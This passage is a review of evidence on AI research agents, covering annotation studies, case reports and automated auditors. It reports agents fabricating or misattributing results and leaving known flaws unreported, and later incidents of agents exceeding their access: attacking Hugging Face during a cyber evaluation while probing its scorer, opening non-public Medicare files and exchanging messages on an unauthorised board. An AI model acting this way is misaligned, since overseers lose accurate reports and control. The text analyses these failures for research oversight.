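where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching decisions and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The annotator matched the experts on 92.1% of decisions about whether a run showed a pattern. Chance alone would produce about 68%, since most patterns are absent from most runs, and kappa was 0.75. For the four root causes it was 0.83. The experts had reached 0.85 among themselves, after five rounds in which they also refined the definitions.

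A single call to Claude Opus 5, given only the transcript, scored 0.53 on the patterns. It found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while the full annotator found 80.7%. The full annotator's access to the files probably explains much of the difference, but it also followed a longer, more structured procedure.

These scores are good, but they are averages, and Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual patterns. They consider the labels for depth less certain because those require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, and the most frequent pattern is in that group. If the scores are pooled across patterns, they imply that the experts found about 11 patterns per run in the sample, whereas the annotator recorded 16 per run in the full set. If the annotator applied labels more readily in the full set, the agreement on the sample overstates its accuracy.

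A bigger limitation is that the annotator had a quota. An analysis normally had to list at least 28 problems, including at least ten in execution and three in the review stage, or a checking program rejected it. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more. Runs with little to examine had a lower minimum. The rule was meant to prevent superficial annotation, and each problem needed concrete evidence, such as a line in the log. Even so, an excellent paper would have received a long list of problems. The rates are therefore better evidence of which kinds of problem an intensive search finds than of how many runs were unsound.

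### Does the fault lie in the model or the harness?

Fei and colleagues argue that the deficit comes from the models, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of harness and model. But no model ran in more than one harness, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. Six of the eight combinations used the same harness, Claude Code.

The recurring patterns could equally come from something all the runs shared. Agents on the open-ended tasks worked through the same six stages, with a review at the end but no requirement to revise. The annotator's quota also pushed the totals for different systems closer together, because it applied to both strong and weak runs.

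Comparing the six models in Claude Code is more informative because the harness stays the same. The annotator found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. This is good evidence that fabrication depends on the model. The agent noticed a flaw and left it in 82 to 92 runs, depending on the model. The similarity across models could come from a weakness that all six share or from the setup.

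Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of that pattern, at 60 runs, but this doesn't mean it was more careful, because an agent that notices fewer flaws has fewer to leave uncorrected. The annotator judged Gemini's self-review superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8.

Fei and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the harness, because nothing in the system required the report to change after the review. They suggest that software could reject a report until the agent had changed either the result or the claim, but acknowledge that they did not test such remedies. Running the same model with and without this rule would test it directly. There is reason to expect some effect, since changing only the harness clearly improved GPT-5.4's results in the replication tests by Kohler's team.

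Fei and colleagues doubt that a harness can do much when an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis. They had already instructed agents to name another approach to the question, but the annotator still recorded tunnel vision in 23% of runs.

### Four attempts at a machine-learning paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes far fewer projects in much more detail. In their system, six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments, evaluated results and outlined the paper. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the text. All three models date from 2025, so the episodes below show how agents of that year behaved.

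The team pursued four ideas. One failed during execution and two failed during evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system.

In one of the failures, the agent abandoned its planned method. Claude Code was supposed to combine a tree search, which looks ahead along many possible sequences of actions, with a world model that handles chance events. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an action. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method without the tree search. The test that followed was also too easy to show whether the new method was better than the baseline, because both avoided nearly every catastrophe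 in a small game about crossing slippery ice.

In another project, the agents had to rebuild Dreamer, an established world-model system, as a baseline. They accidentally supplied zeros instead of the real rewards, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, but the agents still tested their hypothesis against it. They described this kind of degenerate output as a successful validation.

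Trehan and Chopra trace such declarations of success partly to the evaluating agent, which tended to rely on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. But the evaluator did notice that the tree search had disappeared, and it rated the Dreamer experiment's fidelity to the plan as low. A separate evaluation step can therefore catch some errors that the agent doing the work overlooks, though four projects are too few to show how often.

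The successful paper began as an attempt to detect jailbreaks, or disguised harmful requests. The system asked a model the same thing several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on the theory that a jailbreak would produce inconsistent answers. When this failed, the agent responsible for revisions turned the project into a study of why. The final paper reports that the method missed 85 to 98% of jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words. One of the new hypotheses concerned the benchmark on which the method had already failed, so testing it there added little new evidence, but the method also failed on a second benchmark.

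This change of direction was sensible. Agents4Science accepted the paper, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept. People had also improved the paper by spotting degenerate output and statistically insignificant results that the agents had not flagged, and by toning down a first draft that stressed the positive findings.

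One acceptance in four attempts does not establish a success rate, because the researchers chose the ideas after consulting experts, ended most of the failed experiments themselves, and picked the fourth idea because it looked feasible. Like a medical case report, the study shows that these failures occur and describes them in detail, but it does not measure how often they happen.

### What a log cannot establish

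The commands and files in a log are strong evidence of what an agent did, but its written reasoning is weaker evidence of why, because a model can give a reason that did not drive its choice. GPT-6-Luna seems to have done this with its "breadth check". The 45 patterns include labels such as "confirmation bias" and "teleological reasoning", which a log cannot fully support if they are read as claims about causes. Trehan and Chopra suspect that agents overstate success because developers train them to be agreeable. That is plausible, but other causes could produce the same log, so testing it would take an experiment that varies the training.

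The categories also depend on what the annotator expects. Fei and colleagues let agents choose their method, but in one published example the annotator faulted Claude Sonnet 5 for finding the original study's design and then using a different one. In another, it faulted the same model for measuring how digital adoption differed between firms of different sizes. The original study had measured prediction error, but the task had not disclosed that target. If an agent had copied the original study, its matching conclusion would have counted as possible contamination under the annotator's rules. Some of these labels therefore show that an agent departed from one published paper, not necessarily that its research was bad.

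Even less evidence supports comparisons with human researchers. Fei and colleagues write that a person who finds a broken baseline has to fix it before publication, but they did not study any people. Human papers also contain overclaims and undisclosed choices. Scientists rarely keep a record of every command and abandoned attempt for an annotator to examine, so nobody knows how many of the 16 patterns per run the same annotator would find in ordinary human research.

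## Agents in real use and incidents outside the test

The evidence so far comes from tests, in which researchers chose the tasks and knew what to look for. Agents also do much everyday research, notably at the companies that build them. Outsiders know about this work mainly from figures the companies publish about themselves and from reports of single cases, usually failures.

### The share of research that Claude leads

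In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* puts the share at less than 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

"Leads" here means level 4 on a scale that Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit. Epoch AI divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far AI has automated each task from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At level 4, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved. Anthropic places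 more than 90% of its AI research at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, and says in its post that its own models did the rating. One weakness is that the company's product is grading itself. Another is that levels 3 and 4 differ in how closely a person directed the work, and much of that may never appear in a message. Epoch AI also calls its list of tasks a "best first attempt". The growth since February is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but another rater could easily get a different figure for August.

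The index also measures only how much of the work Claude does, so a task that Claude led and got wrong would still count toward the 26%. Outsiders may soon be able to look more closely. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees.

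### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated research intern. It uses the term to mean a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

The post also describes an AI classifier that reviewed tasks OpenAI's researchers had given to coding agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. By its judgments, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

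So the success rate without help is less than half the overall success rate for such tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of them, for example, they completed fewer than 35% without help. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition of an intern includes human direction, but it means that a person was often steering even when the task was less than a day's work.

The classifier's figures leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. It is easy to check whether a repaired program runs, but it can take months to find out whether a surprising result is real, so the exclusion probably removes much of the work that is hardest to judge. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, presumably ones they expected an agent to handle.

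By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each person. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure measures how much work the company delegates to agents, and warns against treating it as the number of researchers agents could replace. That seems right, since the total includes time agents spend on failed approaches.

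Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, which may explain some of the increase. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. Neither company has published a count of results that researchers accepted and later found to be wrong.

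### 936 agents with a shared archive

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 studies with code and data and reviewed one another's work. The project's full archive is public, including the chat logs. According to Maier, the human operators supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small open-weight language models, so anyone could check a result by running code.

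The agents corrected themselves more readily than earlier tests suggested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own work before publishing it, often within hours. Across the whole project, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Incentives may explain part of this, because the community came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones. But nobody knows how many mistakes the 62 agents made, so the 32 corrections could cover most of them or a small fraction.

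The ledger links 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to their output files. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from the files and reproduced every claim they tested. Checking numbers against a ledger, like any comparison of a report with its log, can reveal a misattributed number but not a faulty analysis.

Many of the agents' mistakes were in interpretation, which a ledger doesn't cover. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed, when the experiment may have been too small to detect one. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement, which could have happened even if the ledger had a correct entry for every number in the plot.

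In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editor and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each, and flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. When the referees ran out of credit and stopped working, the editor read the code of three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code did not match the claims in any of them. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

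The referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions described the limitation. They apparently reacted to the mention of a weakness even when the authors had dealt with it. A guest editor did better by turning 276 criticisms into scripts and running them on the papers' data. The major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases and the minor ones in 24 of 120.

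### The weak record on new ideas

In the first of two comparisons, Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models rate 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agent papers scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well their claims fitted the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 points higher on significance.

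These scores deserve little weight. The Gemini raters read only text, and the same project tested 21 configurations of AI judges that also read only text. Every one failed a simple check against text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

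The second comparison is about continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It covers 125 agent studies and 166 human papers that major conferences accepted.

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

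The gap is large, but the comparison favours the humans because the table includes only their accepted papers, which conferences select for novelty and for beating baselines. A fairer test would compare the agents with everything that people submitted. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test setting that the agents had built themselves and didn't attempt a solution.

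Sharing results didn't help much either. Chains of citations between agent papers were no deeper than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring others. The financial analysts in Gao and Xiao's experiment had similarly copied the highest-rated reports.

### A small error that later steps inherited

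The case report *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a small mistake by an AI chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule has a known side effect on the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The agent carried on and based its later steps on the wrong answer. Such an error can change which tools an agent calls and which evidence it uses, so a later step can be reasonable given what came before and still be wrong.

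Tests of other drug-research agents show one way errors like this can begin. Programs often represent a molecule as a line of text, which an agent copies from one tool to the next. If one character is wrong, the text can describe a different molecule, and the next tool will calculate that molecule's properties without reporting an error.

*PRAXIS* (2026) examined 30 cases in which an agent had to identify a drug. Without a check on the identifiers, a third of the cases would have gone into later steps with the wrong molecule or with uncertainty about how the molecule's atoms are arranged in space. The system repaired all 13 chemistry errors by looking up the drugs by name in ChEMBL, a public database of molecules.

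*DrugCoding* (2026) compares an agent built for drug discovery with three general-purpose agents. The last column shows how many actions used the wrong molecule when the agent had chosen the right tools in the right order.

| Agent | Failed evaluations | Crashes and unreadable output | Actions with the wrong molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugCoding | 232 | 58 | 111 |
| Codex | 1,040 | 226 | 494 |
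| Claude Code | 1,133 | 367 | 398 |
| Kimi | 1,290 | 529 | 463 |

The general agents used the wrong molecule about four times as often as the specialised one, whose developers ran the test. Codex crashed less than the other two general agents but used the wrong molecule most often, so judging these agents by how smoothly they ran would have misled a user. A second test compared the specialised agent with Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench. The three systems failed only 8 to 15 evaluations each, and none of those failures was a crash.

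Records of visible errors can miss the important ones. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) followed an agent through drug-discovery campaigns and counted an operational error whenever a tool interaction observably failed, for example through a timeout or malformed input. It counted a recovery as autonomous if the agent then completed the operation without human help. This definition makes errors easy to count, but it would not count a case where the agent got a valid answer about the wrong molecule.

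Some failures don't arise from any single step. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous system for making new materials, whose claims about novelty and yield needed correction or were disputed after it had finished. The paper recommends that agents record which earlier files each result came from, what evidence supports each claim and where a person intervened, so that readers can later trace a disputed claim back through the whole run.

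### An agent that refused to continue

In a more recent case, the agent noticed the problem and stopped. Exin Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in San Francisco, gave an agent a mouse with epilepsy, a list of 19 gene therapies and control of motorised surgical equipment. The agent chose the therapy and the injection site, then operated the needle. A veterinary surgeon opened the skull, approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors, according to Últimas Noticias' *Una inteligencia artificial eligió la terapia y operó el cerebro*, which is based largely on the company's own account.

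After an interruption, the agent calculated a needle position of 34 millimetres on an axis where the equipment reaches only 30, and it refused to continue. The team reset the reference point, but the result was the same and the agent refused again. It was right, because manual movements during an earlier pause had made the equipment's coordinates inaccurate.

The physical limit made this error easy to detect. If the shift had left the needle within the 30 millimetres, the number alone would not have revealed the error, and only the camera and the surgeon could have protected the mouse. Data analysis rarely has such a limit, and a table missing a quarter of its rows can still load without an error.

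The repair was less reassuring. The agent followed its instructions not to change the equipment's code. According to ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, which draws on a report in *Wired*, the researchers had a second agent change the code without telling it that an operation was under way. In another account, a researcher made the change by hand. If ynet's version is correct, the safeguard restricted only the agent that had information about the mouse.

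The choice of model is another reason for caution, because a refusal offers limited protection when the user can try another model. Claude Opus 5.5 had refused to guide the needle, and Claude Opus 5 had stopped when faced with the live animal, both over concern that they might not be able to finish the procedure. The company then tried Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed. According to the company, the mouse is recovering well, but there is no data yet on whether the therapy reduced the seizures.

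### Unauthorised actions and how long they went unnoticed

The surgeon was watching the agent work. In two incidents at OpenAI, the company took between nine days and more than six weeks to learn what its agents had done.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out.

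The agents' task was a cyber evaluation, a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents in laboratory tests also pursue scores in unintended ways, but usually the only harm is a misleading result.

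The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Without knowing what the agent had been asked to do, it is hard to tell whether it broke a clear instruction or followed a vague one and opened files it should never have been able to reach.

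The difference may exist because an attack disrupts its target, giving the target a reason to investigate, while someone who opens a file may leave everything working as before. If so, the actions that cause the least disruption will tend to go unnoticed for longest. Errors in research reports are even harder to notice, because the person who relies on a wrong number usually has no reason to suspect it.

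After the July discovery, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models train, then restored it with more restrictions and wider monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it added further limits after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Restricting one model can therefore leave the total amount of work nearly unchanged, and the effect on safety depends on how well the company supervises the models that take over.

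### Why the cases do not give a rate

Case reports don't establish how often agents fail, because they cover only some of the failures and usually omit the total number of runs. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised to publish more regularly, according to The Business Times. Six incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs but very few in a billion.

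The count of failures also includes only the incidents the company discovered. If it discovers one in ten, six reports mean about 60 incidents. Better monitoring would raise the number of reports even if the agents behaved as before, so a rising count wouldn't necessarily mean that agents were failing more often.

Detection delays have a similar bias, because the delay is known only for incidents that have been discovered. An action from June that takes a year to surface is missing from any list drawn up that November. The delays on such a list will therefore look shorter than those of all incidents. Medical researchers allow for patients who are still waiting for an outcome, as in the study of 7,802 eyes, but they know how many such patients there are, whereas nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered.

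Anthropic reports that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that the monitor that screens each action beforehand blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the count excludes harmful actions that the monitor missed. Estimating the rate of misbehaviour would require people to check a random sample of both blocked and permitted actions.

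*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes that companies track incidents in which an AI system subverts its instructions or oversight, alongside measures such as how researchers spend their time. Companies could then at least compare the incidents with the amount of work that agents do. To find ordinary research errors, a company could pick a hundred finished agent reports at random each month and have someone redo the analysis. This would be expensive, but it would include reports that nobody had reason to doubt.

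## How well automated auditors check a finished report

Few reports will get a full check by hand, but software can do part of the work in three ways. An AI judge is a language model that reads the report, usually with the code and logs, and answers a rubric's yes-or-no questions. It can assess anything the rubric covers, but its verdict is one model's opinion. A tracing program looks for the result file that each number in the report came from. It gives the same answer every time, but it checks only numbers. Software can also rerun the code and compare the results, which requires computing power and all the original data and model files.

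### What 540 judgements recorded

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these methods. It uses the files released with *Into the Unknown*, where 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had graded each paper four times, and 450 of the 540 judgements were integrity failures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the verdicts by criterion to see why papers had failed.

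| What the criterion checks | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| The claimed work took place | 26% |
| The paper treats its baselines honestly | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
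| The code contains no typed-in results | 1% |

Many failures were small discrepancies between the papers and the records of the agents' work. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed criterion doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or took it from the wrong result. To find out, the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, metric or experiment, and six had no source in the files. Misattribution accounts for 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after correcting for how the team drew its sample.

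One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's score. Another reported a single run's result as the average of three runs. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but that number appeared in its files only as the time in seconds that a step had taken.

The timer example shows why the 81% may be too high. Result files hold so many numbers that a wrong value usually matches something by chance. When the team altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry. So if an agent had invented the figure of 1.57, it would probably still have been counted as misattributed. The 0.9992 is much better evidence of misattribution, because the matching entry records the same quantity for a different method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line, so misattribution is probably still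 the larger problem. The six numbers without a source don't prove fabrication, since some came from earlier papers and the agent may have calculated others while writing.

The same coincidences defeat the simplest automated check, which is to search the files for each reported number. Suppose the report on speed limits contained these four claims:

| Claim in the report | Where the value occurs in the files | Does a search find it? | Is the claim supported? |
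|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries fell by 18% | An earlier model that counted some injuries twice | Yes | No |
| Serious injuries fell by 7.4% | The final model, for serious injuries | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed fell by 2.6 km/h | The seconds taken to load a map | Yes | No |
| Traffic fell by 5.3% | Nowhere | No | No |

The search accepts three claims, but only one is supported. In the real papers, it accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

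### How the checker traces a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that uses no language model. It extracts every number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. With each number, it keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It looks for each number's source only in files the experiments produced, such as result tables and logs. It ignores the agent's notes and code because a number there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

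The program then looks for matching values, allowing for rounding. A reported 0.8749 matches a stored 0.87487, and 8.04% matches 0.0804. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as long tables of raw values.

Next, it scores how well the words around the claim fit the words attached to each matching entry:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

where $C$ is the set of meaningful words around the claim and $E$ is the set in the entry's label and file name. If the claim has nine such words, the entry has six and they share three, there are 12 different words in total and the score is 3/(√12 × √9), or about 0.29. With only one shared word, it would be about 0.09. The program requires at least 0.12.

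A wrong number can still score well when a file contains many similar results with similar labels. The program therefore also scores ten decoys, which it creates by raising or lowering the last digit of the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so the decoys for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies a number only if it scores higher than all ten decoys, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that a person check the rest.

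One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749. The best match was an entry labelled half-chain entropy, which scored 0.38, and no decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. Annotators who had not seen the program's verdicts labelled the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

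The two tests protect against different errors. On the labelled claims, the context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%, and the decoys did not raise it further. But the decoys reduced the acceptance of deliberately altered values from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent invented results.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Of the 85 claims the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. In the papers that the team had set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified claims were traceable, but the program covered only about 23% of all numerical claims.

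The program did not certify 126 of the labelled claims, but 80 of those were traceable. A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would have been wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. The team examined 37 of the traceable numbers the program missed. In 18 cases, a different entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the correct one. In 13, the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several numbers, and in six, the decoys matched equally well.

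The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the team labelled 48 claims separately and agreed on 45, although one had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. The same person later relabelled 20 earlier claims and changed five, each time towards misattribution. Some of the 78 certified claims labelled "traceable" may therefore be misattributed too.

The program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. Unusually, the official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity highly, although the program certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge checked two or three headline figures per paper and that these were correct, but that many of the others could not be traced.

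Untidy file labels could produce the same gap. The team argues against this explanation because the program found similar shares of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol (50%) and for the other agents (49%). But the team deliberately drew about 40% of the sample from certified claims, whichever agent wrote the paper, which makes the two shares more similar. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether some agents' files are harder for the program to read.

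### An AI verifier on the same claims

The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. The table covers 129 labelled claims that were not used to tune the program, of which 94 were traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were traceable | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
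| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Tracing program | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Both Opus and the program | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Opus accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers among the labelled claims, almost three times as many as the program. But it also accepted far more claims in total, so its acceptances were about as trustworthy as the program's in this sample. Opus would probably do somewhat worse on an ordinary paper, because the sample contains an unusually large share of claims that the program could certify. Among the other claims, only 80% of the numbers Opus accepted were traceable.

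The two work best together. A reader can rely on the provenance of numbers that both accept, and use Opus's answers on the rest to decide which to check first.

### A second judge on the same papers

A tracing program can't check whether a paper describes its method correctly, so a benchmark still needs a judge to do that. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the official instructions, rubric and grading code. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that papers failed under each judge.

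| Developer of the agents | Papers | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, but Opus passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity (40%) and Astra passed only six (20%). They agreed on 22 papers, and no expert settled the other eight, so nobody knows which pass rate is more accurate.

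The share of criteria that Opus marked as unmet was only 5.4 percentage points lower on average, but this doubled the number of passes because a single unmet criterion fails a paper. A claim that an agent "passes 40% of integrity checks" therefore means little without the name of the judge. A ranking of agents by the same judge is easier to trust.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues rule out chance because both judges were consistent when they regraded papers, but Opus had graded only four of the 30 papers more than once. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, both judges graded 52 papers four times. Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times on 87% of papers, and Opus did so on 69%. Yet Opus was more consistent on individual integrity criteria, at 93% compared with 88% for Astra. Opus's inconsistent ratings must therefore have fallen more often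 than Astra's on criteria that decided whether a paper passed.

### Do judges favour their own developer's models?

Measured in percentage points, Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. Their failure rate fell by 8.6 points, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open-weight ones, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents also had too few failures for their rate to fall by 8.6 points. In relative terms, their failure rate fell by 63%, more than the 51% fall for Anthropic's agents.

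There is better evidence of favouritism elsewhere. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges on tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. For each judge, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that it passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

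A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On coding problems, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 20 for GPT-5, and close to 1 for several other models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio is high partly because it rarely approved other models' faulty code.

A judge could show this bias without recognising its own work. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when grading the program, and a clear rubric would not prevent that. On another set of tasks, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

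GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers in *Into the Unknown*, but a second judge from a rival developer also found the fewest faults in OpenAI's papers, which gives some reassurance about GPT-6 Astra's lead. *GAUGE* (2026), which has AI judges rate agents in simulated conversations with users, likewise found a bias in scores that left the ranking almost unchanged. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, by a margin 0.75 points larger than its margin for other agents. Either judge could be the biased one, because the comparison measures only the difference between them. Their rankings still had a correlation of 0.92.

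### How often AI judges agree with experts

AI judges agree with people most often when they have something definite to look up. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), reviewers manually checked 272 AI verdicts on brain-imaging analysis and confirmed 261 (96%). In none of the other 11 had the AI mistaken a supported claim for an unsupported one or the reverse. The reviewers could apparently see the AI's verdicts, which tends to raise agreement.

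*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with each other much more when they had an answer key. Three judges used a list of errors that the researchers had planted in a paper to decide whether a review had spotted one, and the correlations between their votes were 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar panel judged whether criticisms of unaltered papers were valid, with no such list, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58.

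Judging whole reports is closer to the second task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three AI judges agreed only moderately with experts on analytical reports and disagreed with one another, so the researchers relied on the experts' figures. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge and people with relevant degrees chose between pairs of automated research reports. The judge agreed with an individual person 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two people agreed with each other less often than that, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the question.

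### Running the code again

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ReAgent, an auditor that reads an agent's code and runs it. ReAgent lists a paper's claims and finds the code that should carry out each one. It then installs the software, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper. It may repair a file path but must not change the method.

ReAgent was tested on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system with 188 released projects. Of these, 92 were excluded, most of them because datasets or model files were unavailable. Manual checks of the remaining 96 found that 33 reproduced their reported numbers and 28 had code that did not match the paper. Eight projects were in both groups, so an auditor that only re-ran the code would have passed eight misleading papers. By reading the code, ReAgent caught seven of them.

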